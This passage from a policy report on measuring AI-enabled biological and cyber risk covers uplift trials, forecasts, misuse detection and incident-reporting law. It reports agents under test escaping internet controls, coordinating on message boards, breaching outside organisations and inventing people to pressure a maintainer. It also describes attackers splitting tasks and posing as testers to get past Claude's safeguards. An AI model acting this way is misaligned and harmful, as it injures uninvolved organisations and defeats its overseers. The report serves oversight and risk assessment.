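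The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt. Active Site provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and tested the tasks separately, so success wouldn't show that someone could do the whole job alone. However, participants had only eight weeks and couldn't study outside working hours or ask other people for help, limits that a real attacker might not face.

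### Bad advice or unskilled hands

Some people took the result to confirm that a lack of tacit skill is what stops novices. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND tested this by examining the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) focuses on the DNA assembly task, in which participants had to choose the right materials and method before starting the physical work.

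Of the 60 people who requested materials, 27 used the wrong materials in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method. The other 29 had plans that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) finished the task. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 as having chosen the correct materials, which made it look as though most had failed in the lab work. But many had requested several items, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones.

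Choosing materials involves no physical skill, so a model should be able to help with it. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models often gave wrong advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The newer models also handle poorly worded questions better, which matters most for novices.

By a rough calculation, if a newer model had given all 60 people a workable plan and 41% had still succeeded at the lab work, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose a workable plan may also have been better at the physical work. It also covers only one of the three core tasks. Physical skill was a barrier too, since 17 people failed despite having a workable plan. The reanalysis weakens the claim that better models can't help novices much, but it doesn't show how much they would help.

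### How a sound trial goes out of date

Active Site registered its main outcome in advance, assigned people at random and scored the samples blind. These precautions make the comparison between the two groups trustworthy, even as newer models come out. But the laboratory work took place in 2025, so the result may not describe what a novice could do with today's models.

The trial began in June 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. Participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last few days, so most of the work relied on models that are now more than 17 months old. Hong and colleagues warned against using the result to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

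Different parts of the finding also go out of date at different rates. The difficulty of keeping cells alive has presumably changed little since 2025, so an assessor can still learn from how many novices failed with the internet alone. But the quality of models' advice may have changed a great deal. To check this, testers can give new models questions that participants asked in the original trial. This would cost far less than repeating the trial, though it can't show how people would have acted on the better answers.

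The 2026 computer-based study of novices also used older models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Until someone repeats the laboratory trial with newer models, assessors have to guess how much those models would help a novice do laboratory work.

### Safeguards before proof

Developers had to make decisions before these laboratory results existed. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which include stronger filters against requests related to weapons. Anthropic had no definitive evidence that the model had crossed its threshold but couldn't rule it out. OpenAI gave a similar reason for treating ChatGPT Agent, and then the reasoning version of GPT-5, as High capability in biology. Google DeepMind added protections to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after the model set off an early-warning alert.

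In the Active Site trial, novices with models from the same period did no better on the main outcome, but the trial couldn't exclude a doubling of their success, and Anthropic's own tests had found 2.53-fold uplift on other work. The result therefore doesn't show that these companies overreacted. An unnecessary filter mostly inconveniences legitimate biologists, and a company can remove it later, whereas nobody can undo an epidemic. Epoch AI similarly judged that Anthropic was largely justified, because existing tests make it plausible that models enable amateurs to make biological weapons, although they give no strong evidence of it.

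Peppin, Reuel, Casper and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, argued that anyone who claims AI increases biological risk needs both a sound account of how it would do so and a robust way to test that account. They examined two such accounts, one in which language models provide information and plans and one involving specialised biological tools. They concluded that the evidence at the time did not support the concern. They also made the good point that assessors should look at the whole chain of steps to harm as well as test what a model knows.

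Brent and McKelvey reached the opposite conclusion a year later, but the two groups partly use different standards of evidence. Brent and McKelvey ask whether a model can give accurate guidance through the important steps, while Peppin and colleagues want evidence that the guidance would remove a barrier that stops people. Models have met the first standard increasingly often. The Active Site trial provides partial evidence on the second for older models, but it did not cover obtaining materials.

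The evidence also matches some thresholds better than others. The trial's participants, who were undergraduates, were fairly close to the people described in OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons. But the trial can't show whether a model could replace the rare specialist described in Anthropic's higher threshold, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that uplift may depend on how much users already know.

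### Biological design tools

Biological design tools matter as well as general-purpose models. They are AI models trained on data such as genetic sequences and protein structures, and they can propose new proteins or predict how a mutation might affect a virus. Vaccine designers need such predictions, but an attacker could misuse them. The main concern with chatbots is that they could help more people make known threats, while design tools could help skilled people make new ones.

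RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, created a Global Risk Index for AI-enabled biological tools in 2025. They started with 1,131 tools from 76 countries, sorted them into eight categories and selected 57 at the frontier of capability for detailed assessment. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) lists the main criteria as a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities, maturity and availability, which the researchers combined into a score.

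| Rating | Number of tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Red, action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber, case-by-case review | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action required | 29 | 51% |

More than 60% of the red tools are fully open source. The 23% applies only to the leading tools that the researchers selected, and is weak evidence about the other thousand or so. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* points out that the index also doesn't name the 57 tools. Publishing a list of the most dangerous tools would help attackers, but outsiders can't check the ratings without one.

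Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Only 3.2% of them have any documented safeguards, with the share at 95% for frontier language models and 1.4% for the rest. Only 2.5% of all the models have a documented risk assessment. Many of the tools presumably pose too little danger to need safeguards, so the low overall share is less worrying than it would be for the red tools alone.

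Epoch AI may also have missed some safeguards. It used AI to extract most of the data and checked by hand every model reported to have safeguards, which catches false claims but not omissions. Existing safeguards may not work, either. For example, if a developer leaves dangerous sequences out of the training data but releases the model's parameters, someone else can train the model on those sequences later.

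Training compute is a poor way to decide which tools to examine. Reported figures for biology models run from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ operations, so even the largest is below the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. Epoch AI thinks the amount and quality of data limit these models more than computing power does. Villalobos and Atanasov's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* reports rapid scaling from 2017 to 2021, then a notable slowdown, in an earlier dataset of over 360 models. Yet most of the 57 leading tools in the index had appeared in the 18 months before the research.

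The distinction between chatbots and design tools is also becoming less clear. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) focuses on tools that help with biological design or planning, especially when AI agents use them. An agent that can choose a tool, run it and explain the output could make the tool useful to people who couldn't operate it themselves. Assessors would miss this if they tested the agent and the tool only separately, so they should also test the combinations that users are likely to try.

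An index published once will soon leave out the newest tools, so RAND is building a continuously updated version, described in its *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. Automated searches will eventually look for new tools, and a language model will help screen them before experts review the most important ones. RAND will publish summaries and share the detailed assessments with trusted governments.

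### What forecasters got wrong

Because there are so few incidents to count, researchers have also asked experts to estimate the risk directly. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained several hypothetical capabilities. Experts take such small probabilities seriously because an increase of 1.2 percentage points in the risk of 100,000 deaths is equivalent to 1,200 expected deaths a year.

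One of the hypothetical capabilities was matching a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most experts didn't expect a model to do this until after 2030, but o3 had done it by April 2025. A government that had planned around the experts' median date would have been years late. o3's result doesn't by itself mean the risk has reached 1.5%, because that estimate assumed other capabilities too.

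Forecasters made a different mistake about the Active Site trial. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) how many novices would complete the core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
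| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the worst predictions even though they knew the most about the work, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. There were only 17 virologists, so the difference between the groups may be partly chance.

Together, the two studies suggest that experts underestimated how quickly models would improve at tests and overestimated how much this improvement would help novices in a laboratory. Assessors should therefore raise their estimate of the risk less for a higher test score than for a comparable improvement in a laboratory trial.

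After learning the trial's result, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters had disagreed widely at first, with the middle half of their estimates ranging from 0.005% to 1%. The range narrowed after they saw the result and each other's forecasts.

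Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to predict the results of repeating the trial with newer models. The median forecast was that 7% of novices with AI would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the forecasters would put the outbreak risk at about 0.7%. The 7% forecast may be too low, because Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held novices back. They think future trials could find greater uplift.

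## Detecting misuse and incidents in the real world

Laboratory trials and cyber ranges show what people and models can do under conditions that testers choose, but not whether anyone is using a capability to do harm or whether the defences of a real hospital or ministry hold. Evidence on those questions comes from developers' logs, victims' computers, DNA suppliers, sewage samples and the incident reports that some laws now require. Most of it arrives after an attack has begun, and some is collected only because somebody decided to look for it.

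### How developers find misuse on their own services

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can examine what customers ask it to do. Automated filters flag suspicious conversations. Investigators then look for patterns across many requests or several accounts, because a single request is often ambiguous. For example, a criminal and a hired security tester may both ask a model to check whether a password works.

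Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks* (2026) reports that these were only some of the accounts banned in that period, chosen because Anthropic had enough detail to assess the attackers' techniques. The most common use was building offensive tools such as malware, which occurred in 67.3% of the accounts (about 560), according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). That share may not hold for all criminals who use AI, because malware is easier to recognise in a log than a request to polish a fraudulent email, which looks much like ordinary use.

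Developers also publish case studies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyber operations, fraud and biological misuse. The company chose the most notable and novel cases and states that they aren't typical, so they show what attackers have managed to do but reveal very little about how often it happens. Anthropic also estimates the "uplift" in these cases, meaning the extra speed, scale and depth that attackers got from AI. These estimates are the investigators' judgement. Nobody ran the same attacks without AI for comparison, as researchers would in an uplift trial.

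### The 2025 espionage campaign

The best-known case is still one that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It mapped the operation over ten days, banning accounts and notifying victims as it went, and published its report in November.

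The group built software that split each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The operators also posed as employees of security firms doing defensive tests. These tactics worked long enough for the group to launch the campaign, but the sustained volume of activity eventually triggered detection.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the move from exploring a network to attacking it, the use of stolen credentials, and the final selection of data to steal. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. At the upper end of both ranges, the person contributed only 4% of the total time, so the 80–90% estimate depends on how one measures the work. Human time probably mattered more than its share suggests, because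 people spent it on the most important decisions.

Claude also made the operators' work harder, because they had to check its results. It often overstated its findings, and sometimes reported credentials that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source software, and the group's own code mainly connected them.

Some security researchers doubted the account when it appeared, partly because Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other defenders can search for on their own networks. Outsiders therefore couldn't check the attribution to China or the degree of automation. Anthropic also sells AI to defenders and recommends in its report that security teams use more of it. These are reasons to treat the percentages with caution, though they don't make the basic account implausible.

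If that account is right, tests of unaided models at the time would have underestimated the attackers. Models working alone were still getting stuck early in one of AISI's ranges. The attackers got further against real organisations because they had built their own scaffold and could step in at difficult moments.

### Cases from 2026

By September 2026, Anthropic had seen every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, working in the same way. A Russian-speaking group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and its methods and targets match those of Russian state espionage. The group's AI agents monitored whether security products had detected its malware. When one had, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected again. Defenders have long relied on attackers having to replace their tools each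 time they are caught, and this automation makes replacing them much easier.

Other operators, who Anthropic suspects are affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters, stole data for extortion. One broke into a software company and used that access to take data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. The same operator also collected login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another breach, the attackers used one stolen token to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. The hospital in the earlier example would have little time to react to an intruder that fast.

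CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, also highlights an operation in which Chinese undergraduates produced exploits. Cases like this support Anthropic's warning that an attack's sophistication no longer shows who is behind it.

Only one of the cases, the illicit copying of a model's abilities, involved Anthropic's most capable model families, Fable and Mythos. The damage in the other cases came from less capable models. Safeguards may have kept attackers away from Fable and Mythos, or attackers may have used them without being detected.

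### What defenders see from the other side

Victims and security companies see different parts of an attack, and can sometimes corroborate a developer's account. Anthropic notes that in July 2026 Microsoft described the method the Russian-speaking group used to steal data from guests on hotel networks. Microsoft could recognise the technique without seeing the group's conversations with Claude, and Anthropic could connect it to an AI-driven operation.

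Evidence from victims can also reveal misuse of models that no developer monitors. In 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team found malware that sent requests to an open-weight model and ran the commands it got back. Google's threat analysts later linked the malware to Russian military intelligence. The investigators learned of the model's role from the malware. If the attackers had instead used the same model on their own computer to prepare ordinary malware, the victim's machine might have held no sign of AI.

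Another possible signal is the time between the release of a patch for a flaw and the first known attack that exploits it. Google's Mandiant unit put the average at 63 days in 2018–2019, 32 days in 2021–2022 and five days in 2023. This decline came before AI agents could do much hacking, so a further decline wouldn't by itself show that AI was responsible. The measure also leaves out attacks that nobody noticed.

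How quickly attackers exploit a flaw matters more to a defender than whether a person or an AI model wrote the exploit. Suppose a company installs patches once every 30 days, and patches come out at random points in that cycle. Only one in six will be installed within five days of release. If attackers exploit each flaw on the fifth day, the company is exposed to five out of every six flaws.

### When the attackers were models under test

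Several of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened while developers and evaluators were testing models' hacking skills. The models acted against organisations that had nothing to do with the tests, and no malicious user was involved.

| Tester | When the models acted | How the tester found out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May to July 2026 | An alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
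| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April 2026 | A review of old logs after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January 2026 | Further checks in August, while gathering records for METR |
| AISI | 25–28 July 2026 | General security monitoring flagged unusual traffic |

In OpenAI's case, the models were attempting a difficult hacking test with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet, shared discoveries on an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for answers. Before the incident, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. When a task is impossible, a persistent agent has a reason to keep trying routes that nobody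 intended.

About seven weeks before the alert that led it to stop the runs, OpenAI already had some of the evidence, but it lacked a reliable way to combine that evidence and get someone to act on it. An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool also raised an alert on 27 June. The evaluation continued, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

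The disclosure led others to look for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models gaining unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Willison (2026), a software developer who follows AI closely, quotes the count of three incidents, involving six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed. At least two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) puts the number at two, while Good Morning America's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations on their own* (2026) reports that none of the three noticed.

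That first review missed a set of records that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search found no further cases of similar severity. In all four incidents, the testers had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. OpenAI reported a similar mistake at Irregular, where a model mistook a real website for part of the exercise and attacked it. According to the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Meta also found that its models had broken into companies from supposedly closed environments.

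AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents in 10 of 122 runs. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst case, it tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. AISI (2026) repeated that finding in an October follow-up on why the model behaved as it did.

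AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. General network monitoring raised the alert, because AISI had no system for watching the evaluation as it ran. AISI had accepted open internet access as a reasonable risk with earlier models, and it acknowledges that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

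AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), dated 1 October, announced that most evaluation work could resume after the institute had tightened internet controls, added real-time monitoring and changed how it designs tests. The pause was sensible, but it left anyone relying on AISI's results with older information. If the time horizon for hacking tasks doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by about a third in two months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it had rated Critical for cyber, during the pause.

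Similar behaviour has appeared outside hacking tests. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 472* that external researchers had found 18,000 posts on a German message board by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and were using the site to communicate during a web-search task. The Center for AI Safety mentions an agent that broke into a gym's booking system after its user asked it to get him into a class. No one intended an attack in either case, so a search for malicious users would have missed both.

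### DNA orders and disease surveillance

Biology has two checkpoints that don't depend on seeing anyone's conversations with a model. The earlier one is the DNA supplier, since someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence may need to order synthetic DNA. Many suppliers compare orders with databases of dangerous sequences, ask experts to review close matches, and check that the customer has a legitimate reason for ordering. This screening can stop an attempt before anyone makes a pathogen, but it doesn't affect orders from suppliers that don't screen, or someone who takes a pathogen from nature or an existing laboratory.

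Screening software traditionally looks for similarity to known threats, so it could miss a protein that an AI design tool has given a different sequence but the same function. Researchers led by Microsoft tested this in a study published in *Science* in October 2025. They used such tools to redesign 72 proteins of concern, producing more than 70,000 variants, and ran the sequences through four screening programs. Some programs missed many of the variants. After software updates, the programs caught on average about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work.

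The researchers made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the variants would have been harmful. A 3% miss rate is reassuring against an attacker with a single design, but less so against one who can generate thousands, although that attacker would still have to find out which ones work. The study also shows how suppliers can keep this defence current, by testing their software against each new generation of design tools and fixing what it misses before a real order arrives.

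Disease surveillance detects an outbreak only after people are infected. Doctors and hospitals report unusual illnesses, which works best when the symptoms are distinctive. Wastewater testing can pick up an infection before patients seek care, because infected people shed the pathogen's genetic material into sewers. Routine tests detect specific known pathogens. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can also reveal new or engineered pathogens, but it costs more and needs a lot of material to find a rare virus.

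How late the warning comes depends on how fast the outbreak spreads. Suppose infections in a city of a million people start with one case and double every three days. If the system can detect a virus once one person in a thousand has been infected, infections will reach that level after ten doublings, or 30 days. If the laboratory then needs six days to report, about 4,000 people will have been infected by the time officials hear of it. Cutting the laboratory's delay to three days would halve that number.

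In biology, only the model's developer can see misuse early, when someone asks the model for help. Health agencies can detect an outbreak, but much too late for it to serve as a warning about AI. Sequencing may suggest that someone engineered the pathogen, but it can't show whether an AI model helped.

### Incident databases and duties to report

Public databases gather scattered cases in one place. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, accepts submissions, and its editors group reports of the same event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically finds incidents in news coverage. Both help assessors find examples and kinds of failure they hadn't thought of. But they depend heavily on what journalists cover, so they may include a chatbot's embarrassing answer and miss an intrusion that the victim keeps quiet.

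Laws that require developers to report could fill part of the gap. The main ones for frontier models differ in what they cover and how quickly developers must report.

| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Duty since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
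| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents involving frontier models | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incidents involving frontier models | 72 hours | Signed, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

The European code gives developers two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm. In the United States, the president ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, but such an order doesn't suspend a state law by itself.

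The July incidents show how much incident reporting depends on legal definitions. Most of California's categories require death, injury or a catastrophe, and the Hugging Face breach involved none of these. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the breach fits this category. In Europe, The Next Web points out, the reporting rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the breach. Laws written for products on the market are poorly suited to harm that a model causes before its release.

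Another weakness of deadlines that run from discovery is that they don't make developers find incidents sooner. Anthropic had the records of the January incident for about seven months before it found the incident in them, and a 72-hour deadline would not have shortened that time. To get earlier warnings, a law would also have to require developers to monitor their internal models and search their logs.

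### Why the counts mislead

A rising number of incidents is hard to interpret. Suppose a developer bans 500 accounts for hacking one year and 1,000 the next. Misuse may have doubled, or 2,000 customers may have misused the service in both years while the developer caught a quarter of them in the first year and half in the second. The number of customers may also have doubled while the share who misuse the service stayed the same. To distinguish between these explanations, an assessor needs to know how many people used the service and what fraction of misuse the developer detects. Developers rarely publish user numbers in a usable form, and they can only estimate their detection rate, for example by having staff pose as attackers and counting how many get caught.

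Even when incidents are reported as a share of all runs, the rates may not be comparable. Anthropic found unauthorised access in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12. Nine of those ten were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, a rate of about one in five for that model. AISI also counted failed attempts, used a single hard task that was sometimes misconfigured, and deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic counted only successful access, across a much wider set of tests. Neither rate predicts how a model would behave in ordinary use.

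The summer's incidents also came to light close together because one disclosure prompted other companies to search. Anthropic's earliest case had happened in January, so a chart of incidents by publication date would show a sudden wave in July and August that partly reflects the searching. Assessors should record both when an incident occurred and when it was found. A shrinking interval between the two dates would be good evidence that monitoring is improving.

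Attributing misuse to a particular group introduces further errors. Developers link many groups to known actors only with terms such as "suspected" or "consistent with". In one of the extortion cases, according to Anthropic, criminals used a victim's stolen access key to run Claude for about three weeks. The logs would at first have made the victim look like the attacker.

The largest gap in monitoring is open-weight models that people run on their own hardware. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* notes that developers have very little control over how people use such models, and they get no logs. Judging by AISI's cyber tests, an attacker who switches to an open model to avoid detection gives up only a few months of progress. If closed services get better at catching misuse, some attackers will move to open models, and account bans could fall while attacks rise. A fall in bans is therefore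 reassuring only if victims and incident responders report fewer attacks too.

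## Deciding how often to reassess

A test result reflects the models, tools and prices available on the day of the test. How long it stays useful depends on how fast the capability is growing. AISI and others have estimated this growth rate for hacking, so an assessor can roughly calculate how far off an old result is and how early a warning needs to come. A separate question is how soon models that anyone can download will be able to do what only a few closed models can do today.

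### How far out an old result is

If a capability doubles every T months, an assessment that is L months old understates it by a factor of 2^(L/T). The table applies this formula to AISI's two estimates of the doubling time for hacking tasks, and to a hypothetical faster one.

| Age of the result | T = 8 months | T = 4.7 months | T = 2.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 2.4 | 5.3 |
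| 12 months | 2.8 | 5.9 | 28 |

A result's age is counted from the date of the test, not the date of publication. If testers examine a model in January and publish in April, the result is nine months old when a ministry reads it in October. If the length of tasks that the best models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, by then they can handle tasks about 3.8 times as long as the result indicates.

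The formula also gives a retesting interval. A reader who can accept a twofold error needs a new result every T months. That was every eight months on AISI's November 2025 estimate but every four or five on its estimate three months later, so the interval itself needs regular review.

### Setting the warning level below the danger level

A threshold should leave room for capabilities to grow between tests. Stelling and colleagues, who graded the company frameworks, argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. The same doubling time gives a rough estimate of how large the margin should be.

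Suppose an assessor decides that a time horizon of eight hours would be dangerous, and tests every three months. The worst case is a model that scores just below the warning level, because nobody will look again for a quarter. For the horizon to stay under eight hours until the next test, the warning level W must satisfy:

W = 8 / 2^(3/T)

W is about 5.1 hours if T is 4.7 months, but about 3.5 hours if T is really 2.5 months. If an assessor set the level at 5.1 hours and T was really 2.5 months, a model could pass one test and cross the eight-hour line about seven weeks later. By the next test, its horizon would be nearly 12 hours.

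The warning level also needs a margin for response time. If each test takes a month to run and write up, and new safeguards take two more months, the horizon has six months to grow instead of three. The warning level falls to 3.3 hours at the slower doubling time and 1.5 hours at the faster one. Testing more often can't remove the three months of delay, so an organisation that reacts slowly may gain more from preparing its safeguards in advance than from another round of tests.

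These numbers are only an illustration, and two of the assumptions behind them are shaky. One is that growth is constant. A doubling time describes an average, but new models arrive on particular days and are sometimes far above the trend, as Mythos Preview was in April. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, two months of smooth growth would lengthen the horizon by only about a third. Yet GPT-6 Astra, which solved Zero Energy, came roughly two months after GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed it.

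The other assumption is that a single number can represent the danger. Nobody has shown that serious harm begins at eight hours, and a long horizon is weak evidence that a model can avoid detection. The measurement is also uncertain. Lyptus Research's rerun with a larger token budget more than tripled one estimate, a far bigger change than the margin allowed for a quarter's growth. An assessor who thinks a reading could be half the true value should also halve the warning level, from 5.1 hours to about 2.6.

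In biology the calculation hardly works, because no test yields a doubling time that anyone could connect to success in a laboratory. Assessors have to rely on events instead, such as the arrival of a new model that no longer makes the mistakes that held novices back.

### The second clock: when open models catch up

The open-weight gap is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. Developers can't monitor or recall models that people run on their own computers. AISI therefore treats the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

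AISI measured the gap by matching each open model with the closed models that performed most like it and counting the months between their releases. In July 2026 it published results for two open models on its short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on The Last Ones.

| Open-weight model | Short hacking tasks | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older |
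| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The newer estimate describes the leading open model, since DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than that on the simulated network. AISI also gives the network results less weight because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

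The lag in months between open and closed models matters more to a defender than the gap in ability, but a shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gap. When the length of tasks that frontier models can handle doubles every eight months, the best closed model can handle tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as an open model that trails by six to ten months. When it doubles every 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months corresponds to a factor of 1.8 to 2.8. On this rough calculation, open models may have fallen slightly further behind in ability even as the lag shortened.

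The open models were also cheaper. AISI estimated what a 100-million-token run would cost at the developers' advertised prices, and compared the cost per task on tasks that both models in a pair always solved.

| Open model and closed comparison | 100-million-token run | Task both always solved |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | $46 and $85 | $6.12 and $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 | $1.19 and $85 | $0.28 and $12.50 |

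An attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus 4.5. Most of those runs would not get as far, but on tasks that both models could do, the attacker would pay about 45 times less. Actual costs may differ because AISI ran the open models through other providers.

AISI thinks its setup slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get their best performance. Safeguards barely interfered with the tests, and when DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused reverse-engineering tasks, the testers got round this by asking again. The study covered only hacking, so its range can't be applied to biology. AISI's earlier trends report used external data to estimate a gap of four to eight months, which is close to the study's range but doesn't measure the same thing.

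### Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the next candidate for the leading open model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, a week after the model's release. Moonshot was due to publish the weights just after that, so the timing was about the best a testing body can manage with an open model.

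The two institutes used The Last Ones and ExploitBench. ExploitBench contains 41 real, known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and measures how far a model gets from a flaw towards a working exploit. The highest level is running any code the attacker likes.

| Model | ExploitBench score | Flaws taken to the highest level | Average progress on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24% | None | Step 11 of 32 |
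| Kimi K3 | 32% | None | Step 17 |
| Leading American models | 76% | 20 of 41 | Step 28.5 |

Kimi K3 also completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April, so the gap was only about three months when measured by first success. The gap was longer when measured by reliability, because the best closed models succeeded in six or seven of ten attempts. An assessor worried about an attacker with many weakly defended targets should measure the gap by first success, since a one-in-ten success rate is enough for that attacker.

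UK AISI and CAISI call the results preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 limited which tests they could run, and their overall cyber score for the model comes from ExploitBench alone.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers one explanation for the weak exploit scores. A White House adviser had accused Moonshot of distillation, which here means training its model on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would include few examples of that skill. If this is right, filters on closed models also slow down open ones, and open models could lag further behind in hacking than in general ability. But the accusation is unproven, and Moonshot may have trained less on hacking.

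The successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, narrowed the difference within months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), dated 8 December, compares the open model with Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new cyber ranges. AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards and used Kimi as released, and Kimi refused nothing. Faisal (2026) gives the results in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*.

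| Range | Where the model starts | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
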